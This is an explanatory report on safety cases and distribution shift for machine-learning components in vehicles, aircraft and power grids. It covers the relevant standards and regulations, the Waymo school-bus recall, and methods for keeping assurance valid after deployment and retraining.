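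People who build a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they may give too much weight to evidence in its favour. According to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that developers should instead try to show how the system could become unsafe. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft as an example of confirmation bias in a safety case.

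In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this bias is a natural concern. They regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence, but note that reviewers are typically involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end, when changing the design is expensive. They therefore want developers to search for defeaters throughout the project and record them in the case, much as safety engineers keep a log of hazards. Developers can also write a "countercase", which argues that the system is not safe.

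This answers much of Leveson's objection, since searching for defeaters means looking for ways the system could be unsafe. But the same developers may do the searching. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search can itself suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. Gohar and colleagues add that poor documentation makes it possible to game an audit. For instance, a team could appear thorough by listing and resolving many trivial defeaters.

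Independent review has practical limits too. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewers may have to reconstruct the argument from project documents, which can lead them to check its presentation instead of its content. Safety case authors also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. SMIRK's safety case went through peer review with the conflicting limits of 1% and 3% still in it.

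Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater. The card records who raised the defeater and why, the conditions in which it applies, how the team responded, what risk remains and what should trigger a new assessment. The trigger is useful for distribution shift because a defeater that is irrelevant today may become relevant when the car moves to another city. They have tried the cards on two systems, but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

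### Evidence that safety cases work

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees most often checked a case using peer review, defeaters and checklists. They preferred qualitative judgements to numerical confidence scores, and complained of extra work, poor guidance and subjective results. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, so these answers may not be typical of the industry.

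The participants' doubts about numerical scores have some support. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published examples of several scoring methods, and mostly failed or found that the methods gave implausible results. A simpler score counts how many of the listed defeaters a team has resolved, but a car with nine out of ten resolved is still unsafe if the remaining one is that it cannot detect children.

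Interviews cannot establish whether safety cases prevent accidents, and the published applications of AMLAS show only that teams can complete the process. Paterson and colleagues say their continuing evaluation provides qualitative insights into whether the method is feasible and produces a clear case. None of this work compares accident rates in similar systems with and without a safety case. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and companies that write careful safety cases probably differ from others in many ways.

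Researchers could more easily test whether the method helps people find mistakes. They could plant known flaws in a safety case, such as test images from the wrong camera, and compare how many flaws reviewers find with and without a structured search for defeaters. This experiment would test the main reply to the charge of confirmation bias, though a good result would not prove that the method prevents accidents.

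## What standards and regulators require on roads, in the air and in the grid

The sector and the country determine whether a company has to write a safety case and whether anyone outside the company checks it. Technical standards describe good practice, but companies can usually ignore them unless a law or contract refers to them. Regulations are binding, but most of those on automated driving are very recent or not yet in force.

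### Five voluntary standards for road vehicles

A car with a learned stop-sign detector could fail to stop for several reasons, and different standards cover them. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera cable or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise while everything works as designed, such as when low sun hides the sign from a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the learned component, including its training and test data.

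The other two standards, UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, cover the automated driving system as a whole. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for self-driving cars. UL 4600 adds a safety case that extends to infrastructure, company processes and safety culture. ISO/TS 5083 concentrates on design, testing and monitoring after release.

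All five are voluntary. ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 are also the kinds of document that ISO publishes while a subject is still developing, rather than full international standards.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of the data

In January 2025, the British Standards Institution published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use to explain AMLAS, with the same performance targets.

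Developers begin by defining the component's input space. Hawkins defines it both by conditions in the world, written as an operational design domain (ODD), and by properties of the data, such as image size and resolution. Both are necessary because a move to another city can change only the conditions, while a new camera can change only the data.

The standard also requires developers to tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle if the component fails a safety requirement, or meets one only in part of its input space. This may be its most useful provision against distribution shift. If the detector works only up to a certain density of fog, those engineers can make the car slow down in thicker fog or exclude such fog from the ODD.

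Developers must look for gaps in each dataset, work out what caused them and decide whether they could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. They must also plan how to update the dataset when problems appear after deployment. Hawkins turns this into requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Accuracy, for instance, requires each box that a labeller draws to contain the entire sign, including any hidden part. The labellers receive training, and someone checks a random sample of their boxes.

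The German dataset has about 52,000 images showing 43 classes of sign. British regulations define hundreds of signs, so removing the German signs that don't exist in Britain still leaves a dataset that lacks many British ones. This may not matter for finding stop signs, but a general sign reader trained on these images would meet many unfamiliar signs on British roads.

To balance the classes, the engineers merge some wildlife warnings that have too few images into one class, so the detector can no longer distinguish between them. This is probably harmless because a car should slow down for all of them, but merging rare classes would be a poor remedy when the correct responses differ.

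To be complete, the dataset must include every feasible combination of weather, lighting and sign condition. Hawkins gives no counts for these combinations, so readers can't judge how thin the coverage is.

People who did not develop the model assemble the verification data. The stated aim for fog is for the detector to spot stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. But the fog test only checks the detector's score against the 0.90 limit. Nobody measures how well human drivers do on the same images, so the result cannot show that the detector meets this aim.

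The example stops at verification. It mentions one simple run-time monitor, which rejects images that are too dark or noisy and could put the vehicle into a safe state, but does not test it.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations and other tests are credible, and monitor vehicles after release.

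These rules centre on a safety case. The draft that Sidley analysed required that the driving system "shall not cause a collision" but set no numerical limits. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

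The forum adopted the same text under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals, so a vehicle from one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

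Sources disagree on when the regulation will take effect. UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave late July. An official of the UN working party told AFP, in a report carried by CTV News, that it would be January 2027. The January date is much more likely, because countries in the 1958 agreement have six months to object to a new regulation, as the European Commission (2025) explained in a proposal on such votes. Manufacturers therefore probably cannot yet obtain an approval under it as of early December 2026.

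Mutual recognition makes distribution shift a practical problem for regulators. One country may approve a car whose training data come mostly from that country's roads, and the car can then be sold where signs, vehicles and weather differ. The safeguards are the geographic limits of the ODD and any further checks each country makes before allowing driverless operation.

### European, British, Chinese and American rules

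The EU already has binding rules. Under a 2022 European Commission regulation, a manufacturer must obtain type approval from a national authority before selling a fully automated vehicle. The system must recognise when it is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), based on conditions that include rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings and road type. At the boundary, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

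In doing so it should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop. If it detects a fog bank only after entering it, and its sensors reach just 40 metres ahead in the fog, it cannot stop within that range. The regulation therefore also requires the system to anticipate leaving its ODD.

A check that the vehicle is within its operational design domain (ODD) will not detect an unfamiliar input inside that domain, such as a pedestrian in an unusual costume. A separate provision requires the system to detect and respond to road users within its ODD, and another requires manufacturers to have processes for dealing with new traffic scenarios. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account available data on accidents and the performance of careful drivers.

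Another provision addresses the situation in the Cruise crash. After a collision, the vehicle must aim to stop and reach a safe state, and it may not resume normal driving until self-checks or an operator confirm that it is safe. This might not have prevented the dragging, because the Cruise taxi was pulling over rather than resuming normal driving, and its software treated pulling over as a way of reaching a safe state.

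EU approval is generally limited to small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. At that rate, registering a fleet the size of the one Waymo recalled in November as a single type would take about three years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible only for automated valet parking. Its rules for car parks limit speed to 30 km/h and require a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD during operation, which would presumably include adding a ramp.

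Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorisation in addition to type approval, followed by monitoring in use. The law firm CMS says in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* that full implementation should come in the second half of 2027. Permit rules for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that the permit route was unused. The cars in London's first robotaxi service have ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver.

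The UK government's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that vehicles should be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Officials would judge a vehicle by its behaviour, for example whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to road conditions. They expect that if vehicles show these behaviours in assessment, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers.

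That inference is weaker for a learned component than for a person. Someone who slows down for a cyclist in a driving test will almost certainly slow down for one in fancy dress, but a detector may not recognise the second cyclist. The draft does include two principles relevant to distribution shift, which require vehicles to stay within the limits of their authorisation and designers to consider the particular features of the territory where the vehicles will operate.

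From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a vehicle to British users as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). This rule matters for the human fallback because drivers who overestimate a system are less likely to be ready to take over.

China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

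The United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving in March 2026, according to Sidley. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A requirement for a convincing argument fits badly into that system, and Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not write the UN text into its own regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace separate state rules with a federal framework. It lapses in January 2027 if the present Congress does not pass it.

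NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, and states can restrict driverless operation, as California did with Waymo on freeways. Regulators mostly use these powers after something has gone wrong.

### Aviation

A new type of aircraft cannot carry passengers until an authority has certified it, so a learned component on board needs approval even where no rule mentions machine learning. The evidence for approval is hard to produce because conventional aviation software comes with records that trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do this for the millions of weights in a neural network.

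The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it would accept for learned components in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that act without human oversight. Applicants should define an operational design domain for the learned component as well as for the aircraft. They should state the range of each operating parameter and its distribution, meaning how often different values occur.

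If a runway-finding network's ODD allowed approaches at dusk, an airline that began using it mostly on evening flights would stay within the limits but might depart from the stated distribution. Under EASA's approach, the applicant has to consider that change.

Applicants should also show that their data are complete and representative of this domain. In operation, the system should monitor whether its inputs remain within the stated ranges and distributions. The fog experiment by Dario and colleagues showed that such a monitor may raise alarms while the network is still giving correct answers, so applicants need to work out what the crew should do after an alarm.

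The concept paper is guidance. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal contains general specifications, which EASA planned to apply to particular fields of aviation in a second proposal. Neither is binding until EASA adopts a final text, so for now applicants must agree with EASA, project by project, on what evidence is enough.

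### The power grid

Grid rules instead regulate the result. NERC, the non-profit authority responsible for the reliability of the North American bulk power system, enforces mandatory standards for the system's owners, operators and users. One standard requires grid operators to hold enough reserve to cover the largest single loss, such as the failure of their biggest power station. Another forbids them to let the imbalance between supply and demand exceed set limits for more than 30 minutes at a time. Operators must also assess the state of the network at least every 30 minutes.

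These duties are the same whether the demand forecast came from a neural network or a spreadsheet. This is an advantage under distribution shift, because operators must still hold reserves when the forecasting model's training data go out of date. One standard, TOP-010, addresses the software more directly by requiring a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind the half-hourly assessments. An operator who used a learned power-flow model could plausibly include the check for power mismatches in that procedure.

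However, under a rule about outcomes, regulators may discover that a model is weak only after it has failed. If the largest power station on the invented grid described earlier produced 1,500 MW, the grid's 1,800 MW of reserve would meet the requirement even on the day an unseen rise in demand raised the chance of a shortfall to 31%.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the regional body that oversees reliability in Texas, includes a small demonstration forecaster with an average error of 480 MW on a grid whose load peaks at 70 to 85 GW. Dziho notes that the model does not account for weather or holidays. It could therefore look accurate for months and then fail in the first severe cold spell, and the reserve standards would not require an operator to discover this weakness beforehand. Dziho advises companies to fit AI into the existing NERC framework and have people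 review its recommendations, which is sensible but not binding.

NERC's cybersecurity standards have the same gap. According to a post on the industry website Energy Central, most of them predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against its use.

In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expected standards to lag behind adoption. They recommended matching the controls on an AI tool to the possible consequences of using it. A tool that writes customers' energy reports can run with little supervision, but one that operates protective equipment by itself may need a fallback and a manual mode.

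They also describe how large utilities can build and test models, while small ones often buy finished products and have too little bargaining power to get them changed. Small utilities also face lighter regulation. A model that a supplier trained on other companies' networks may therefore end up where the shift is large and the staff are least able to test for it.

The EU's AI Act regulates the model itself, but only in certain roles. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act's explanatory text describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned tool that detects dangerous overheating in a transformer might fit this description, but a load forecaster that helps schedule power stations probably doesn't, because it is part of normal operation.

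Suppliers of high-risk systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, take account of the geographical setting where the system will operate, and monitor the system after sale. Suppliers of grid components assess their own compliance, which national authorities can check later. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act to delay them. The Commission's proposal for the delay set 2 December 2027 as the latest starting date for such systems.

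The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own regulators, who have to take its requirements into account when they write new rules. EASA's proposal is partly a response to this.

### Who has to argue safety, and to whom

| Sector | Who must argue safety | To whom | Evidence about shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, EU | Manufacturer | National approval authority, before sale | Ability to recognise the limits of the ODD; processes for new traffic scenarios |
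| Roads, US | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | No federal authority before sale; NHTSA can investigate later | No specific federal requirement |
| Air, EU | Company applying for approval | EASA, before use | Under EASA's guidance: ranges and distributions of inputs, representative data, monitoring |
| Grid, North America | Nobody, for the model itself; operators must meet reliability standards | NERC and its regional bodies | No specific requirement |
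| Grid, EU | Supplier, if the model is a safety component | Itself, subject to checks by national authorities | Representative data and monitoring, once the delayed duties apply |

Aviation has the most specific expectations about distribution shift, but they are still mostly guidance. The EU's road rules are binding, but they focus on the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) and leave it to manufacturers to argue that the system is safe in much of what happens inside it.

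### The case for and against binding safety cases

The main argument for making safety cases compulsory is that fixed tests cover only conditions that a manufacturer knows in advance and can train for. In a safety case, the manufacturer has to explain why good results should carry over to other roads and seasons, and an authority can reject a weak explanation before anyone is exposed to the risk. Nine crashes had occurred before NHTSA asked Tesla how many of its training examples showed fog or glare. An approval authority could ask that question before a system is sold, although the new UN regulation would not have covered Tesla's system, because it excludes systems that a driver supervises.

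Such a requirement can delay deployment as well as add paperwork. Waymo reports that its vehicles had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about 3 fewer per million miles. A rule that held back 100 million miles of equally safe driving would therefore fail to prevent about 310 injury crashes. British respondents made a similar point about setting the safety standard too high. But the calculation assumes that the delayed vehicles would be as safe as Waymo's are on city streets, which is what the safety case is supposed to establish.

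A compulsory safety case can also turn into box-ticking. The UN text sets no numerical limits, and in the EU manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria, so much depends on assessors who can challenge those criteria. SMIRK's peer reviewers missed its two conflicting limits, even though its safety case was far smaller than one for a real car. American law avoids this dependence by requiring objective standards, but it has no standard to apply to a risk until someone has devised a test for it.

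Rules also lag behind technology. The UN regulation took about ten years to write, and the motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls it the beginning of a framework that will need continued refinement. This objection applies more to detailed technical requirements than to safety cases. A duty to justify the training data still applies when the neural network changes, whereas a fixed list of test scenarios or a cap on registrations can soon be out of date.

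The case for mandatory standards is strongest where an error can injure someone within seconds and no person is there to correct it, as in a driverless car. It is much weaker for a day-ahead load-forecasting model, because the operator covers its errors with reserve power and sees them the next day. A learned device that disconnects power lines by itself is more like the driverless car, but NERC's standards do not require its owner to show that the training data resemble the grid it protects.

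## Keeping a safety case valid after deployment

A machine may operate for ten years or more after an authority approves its safety case, and the case's assumptions can become false in that time. The stop-sign argument described earlier assumes that the test images represent the roads where the car will drive and that the brakes work as specified. A town may install illuminated signs that look different on camera. The brakes wear, and stones chip the glass in front of the camera. The company may also update the planning software so that the car approaches junctions faster, which gives the detector less time to find a sign.

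The original test results are still accurate for the old signs, brakes and planner, but they no longer support the claim that the car will stop.

### Turning an assumption into a measurement

A company can check an assumption in its safety case by measuring something that would change if the assumption failed. Engineers call this measurement a safety performance indicator. Each indicator needs a threshold and a named person who must take a specified action when the measurement crosses it. The table gives two examples with invented numbers.

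| | Vehicle | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The detector misses at most 1 stop sign in 200 | The load forecast is right on average |
| Indicator | Stop signs on the map that the detector misses, per 10,000 passed each week | Average error of the daily peak forecast over 28 days |
| Threshold | 45 misses | 300 MW too low |
| Action | Stop driving in the conditions where the misses cluster, then investigate | Add the average error to the reserve, then investigate |

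The vehicle indicator uses the map in place of labelled images to identify missed signs. The assumption is that vehicles miss at most 50 of every 10,000 signs. If tests before release found a miss rate of 0.3%, a fleet that passes 10,000 signs a week should miss about 30 of them, and chance alone would produce 45 or more misses in a week about once in three years. If the miss rate doubled, the count would reach 45 in about 98% of weeks. These figures assume that misses are independent, but one damaged camera can cause many. The indicator also doesn't count misses of new signs that are not yet on the map.

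The grid indicator applies to the invented grid with 1,800 MW of reserve and forecast errors with a standard deviation of 600 MW. Forecasts that are 300 MW too low on average raise the chance of a shortfall from 0.1% to 0.6%, and 300 MW of extra reserve brings it back down. After a sudden 600 MW rise in demand, the 28-day average would take about two weeks to reach the threshold. The operator could add a faster rule, such as acting after three consecutive days with forecasts more than 600 MW too low. If daily errors are independent, chance alone would trigger this rule in only 0.4% of three-day periods, while a sudden 1,500 MW rise in demand would trigger it within three days about 80% of the time.

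Both actions reduce the risk before anyone knows the cause. Waymo took similar steps after its vehicles drove into flooded roads. While still developing a remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, and all affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped, so a safety case for driverless cars in Texas needs to include the claim that the cars do this. In autumn 2025, a software update made that claim false for Waymo's fleet.

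Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to NHTSA. Its software has a feature that keeps vehicles from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did not cause this problem until Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, in a release dated 20 August and widely deployed in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a vehicle waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, so the vehicle drove on. An update to one part of the software had changed the inputs to another, even though the roads had not changed.

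Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after that first detection. The report mentions no temporary restriction on driving near schools during those weeks.

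NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October based on a single media report. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes a vehicle in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off. The agency considered other incidents likely because Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week.

Reports of Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses continued after the fix. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, complained to Waymo of 19 passings since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo sent a reassuring letter on 5 November. Some of those five may have involved vehicles that did not yet have the fix, but that cannot explain an incident on 1 December (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures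 self-driving cars*). On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations had asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles and listed no collisions and 12 related citations, the last on 14 November. By late January the district had documented 23 passings, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB had opened its own investigation.

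The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident that differed from the recalled behaviour. On 12 January, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus in Austin and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A remote worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, but the hazard could have occurred even if the recalled fault had already been fixed. Counting every passing of a stopped school bus would have captured this incident, which an indicator limited to the recalled fault would have missed.

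Waymo also met the school district in December to discuss collecting data on light patterns, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). It tested two cars with seven school buses from different manufacturers in a parking lot, according to a document from the Oregon Legislature. These steps suggest that Waymo was examining how well its vehicles recognise the buses' signals.

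On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy worked and what caused the later incidents, Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, but the total is confidential, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). At most nine of Austin's 23 passings could have happened after that date, so the agency presumably counted incidents from other places or later months.

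The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The first known event came eight weeks before the installation was finished, and the query came almost 51 weeks after. If 40 of 100 incidents had occurred in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 1.2. Excluding school holidays would make the fall smaller, while adjusting for the growth of the fleet would make it larger. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of times Waymo vehicles met a stopped school bus in each period, which nobody has published.

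Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. But citations are an incomplete measure because someone has to record and report the violation, and Waymo's first known event did not lead to a citation.

The recall establishes that the software released in August had a defect, which Waymo acknowledged. Camera recordings and the NTSB's account show that vehicles also passed buses after the fix. Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had failed to address the issue fully. That is a fair judgement about the hazard, but it is not yet known whether the fix failed or the later incidents had other causes. A commentator quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* said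 that the Austin incidents were not all of the same kind.

### Updating the risk during a drive

Weekly counts come too late to help a car that is entering fog, so dynamic assurance updates an estimate of risk while the machine is operating. ReSonAte, a framework that Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published in 2021, does this with a bow-tie diagram. The centre of the diagram shows the event engineers want to prevent, such as a car getting too close to a pedestrian to stop normally. The threats that could lead to it are on the left, and the possible consequences are on the right. Barriers on the left make the event less likely, and barriers on the right make harm less likely once it has occurred.

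For one threat with one barrier on each side, the expected rate of the consequence is

R(s) = r(s) · (1 − p₁(s)) · (1 − p₂(s))

Here r is the rate at which the threat arises, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two barriers work. All three depend on s, the current state of the car and its surroundings, which includes the weather, component faults and alarms from run-time monitors. If there are several threats, the software adds their rates.

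Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once an hour. In clear weather, the learned detector triggers braking in time in 99.9% of cases, and a separate emergency brake prevents 90% of the remaining collisions. The expected rate is 1 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one collision in 10,000 hours. If the probabilities fall to 95% and 80% in fog, the rate is 1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one in 100 hours. The car could slow down or stop operating when the estimated collision rate exceeds a limit.

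Engineers can estimate the barrier probabilities from simulations. To reduce the number of runs, ReSonAte treats each barrier separately, estimates the effect of one condition at a time and then combines the effects. For four conditions with five levels each, this means covering 20 single levels instead of 625 combinations. The method can miss interactions between conditions. For example, fog at night may be much worse than the separate effects of fog and darkness combined.

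The researchers tested ReSonAte in simulations of a car and an underwater vehicle, so the tests do not establish how accurate its estimates would be on real roads. The multiplication also assumes that, in a given state, the barriers fail independently. If the emergency brake always failed in the same foggy cases as the detector, the collision rate would be one in 20 hours instead of one in 100. The estimate changes with the weather, but the probabilities behind it can go out of date when engineers change the car.

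### New brakes, old shield

Weaker brakes or tyres with less grip can invalidate a safety filter, or shield, just as packed snow can. Suppose its designers assumed the car could brake at 7 metres per second squared, but a workshop fits brake pads that allow only 5.5. At 20 metres per second, the car now needs 36 metres to stop instead of 29. If the shield still starts braking 29 metres from an obstacle, the car hits it at about 9 metres per second.

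The controller learned how strongly the old brakes responded to each command, so with stronger brakes its usual command may stop the car too abruptly for the driver behind to react. The shield would be overcautious with the stronger brakes, but it would still prevent a collision with an obstacle ahead.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the shield and the controller to the vehicle's engineering models. When an engineer changes the mass or braking force in one model, software checks whether the shield's values still match and updates them if not. A neural network has no such values to correct, so the software checks its behaviour instead, for example how often it reaches its goal. If the results are too poor, engineers retrain the network.

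They tested the idea on a simple simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. Its shield used the braking distance

m · v² / (2F)

where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the maximum braking force. They trained five controllers with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. They then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the force from 0.5 to 3.5, with 100 runs per controller for each setting. At a force of 0.5, the vehicle needs four times the distance that the original shield assumes.

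With the old shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. No collisions occurred at any setting with the updated shield, although it intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Retraining the controller helped when the vehicle could accelerate harder than before, but otherwise made little difference. Stolz and colleagues attribute this partly to the vehicle being simple and expect larger effects in complex systems. They did not vary tyres, which would also affect steering, and the simulation had no random disturbances.

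The method works only if someone enters the change in the engineering model. A workshop can do this when it fits new brakes, but gradual wear goes unrecorded, so the company also needs an indicator, such as the deceleration its cars achieve when they brake hard. Waymo knew about its software change, but the school-bus problem still occurred. Engineers could have used a record of which features relied on the new predictions to decide which tests to repeat, but this would have helped only if one of those tests included a vehicle waiting for a school bus.

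### What carries over after retraining

Retraining is a common response to distribution shift, but it replaces the component that the old evidence describes. Only some of that evidence depends on the model's weights.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Carries over if the component's task and the operational design domain (ODD) are the same |
| Proof that a backup controller is safe | Carries over if the vehicle is the same |
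| Test images and their labels | Reusable if they still represent operation and engineers kept them out of training |
| Test results | Engineers must repeat the tests, including those for each condition |
| Proof about the network's outputs | Engineers must repeat it, because the weights have changed |
| Conformal margin | Engineers must recalculate it from the new model's errors |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Needs refitting if it uses the network's features, and a new check of its threshold in any case |
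| Crash record of the fleet | Carries over only as far as engineers can show that the new model behaves like the old one |

Engineers may not have to reassess the whole system when they replace a component. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda published in October, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest giving each component a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees. If the old detector guaranteed a distance error of at most 2 metres and the new one meets that guarantee under the same conditions, the proof for the braking filter still applies.

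A contract protects only the properties it specifies. A new detector could meet the 2-metre limit but reclassify objects more often than the old one, which would matter in a car that discards an object's history after each change, as Uber's did.

An unchanged test score can also hide new errors. Suppose the old model misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians. The new one finds 150 of those 200 but misses 150 others. Both have a miss rate of 2%, but if the new misses are all at night, the car has become more dangerous when used for night-time deliveries. Engineers should therefore compare the two models case by case as well as by condition.

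A test set also becomes less reliable when it is reused to choose among retrained models. Suppose a team trains 20 models, each with a true miss rate of 2%, and tests them all on the same 2,500 signs. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically appear to miss only about 1.5%. The team needs fresh test data to estimate the chosen model's miss rate.

### How much a shift should weaken the evidence

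When a monitor detects a shift, engineers have to decide which parts of the safety case they can still rely on. Zheng and colleagues want assurance cases that operational data can strengthen, weaken or invalidate. They point out that a shift may leave a system safe but invalidate the data behind a monitor's threshold. They call for principled rules on how evidence should change after deployment but do not propose any.

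The effect of distribution shift is partly known for some kinds of evidence. A worst-case proof still holds fully inside the verified set but gives no assurance outside it. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions limits how much coverage a conformal margin can lose. If only the mix of conditions changes, engineers can recalculate the average miss rate from the results for each condition.

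A fleet's past record is harder to adjust. One approach counts each old mile as a fraction w of a new one. Under the calculation for test driving, 275 million miles without a death support a claim of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With w = 0.5, the limit doubles to 2.18, and with w = 0.1 it rises to 10.9. Nobody has an established way to derive w from a shift detector's output. After a camera change, a low w might be appropriate for crashes that depend on perception, and a w near 1 for crashes in which another driver hits a stationary car.

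A usable rule would need a record of the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, so that a new camera would reduce confidence in the detector's test results but not in the braking tests. If two test results depend on the same German images, the rule would have to reduce confidence in both together. It would also have to measure shift in terms relevant to the task, since a change in ceiling colour should not reduce confidence in a robot that avoids obstacles. Zheng and colleagues warn against merging proofs, test results and field data into a single confidence score, so the rule would probably need a separate calculation for each kind of evidence. It would also have to specify when the remaining evidence is too weak for the machine to continue operating.

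Researchers could test a proposed rule on past cases. They might use it to estimate, from only the evidence that Waymo had on 17 November 2025, how likely a vehicle was to pass a stopped school bus, and then compare the estimate with what happened over the following year. This would require Waymo or NHTSA to release the number of incidents and the number of encounters with stopped buses.
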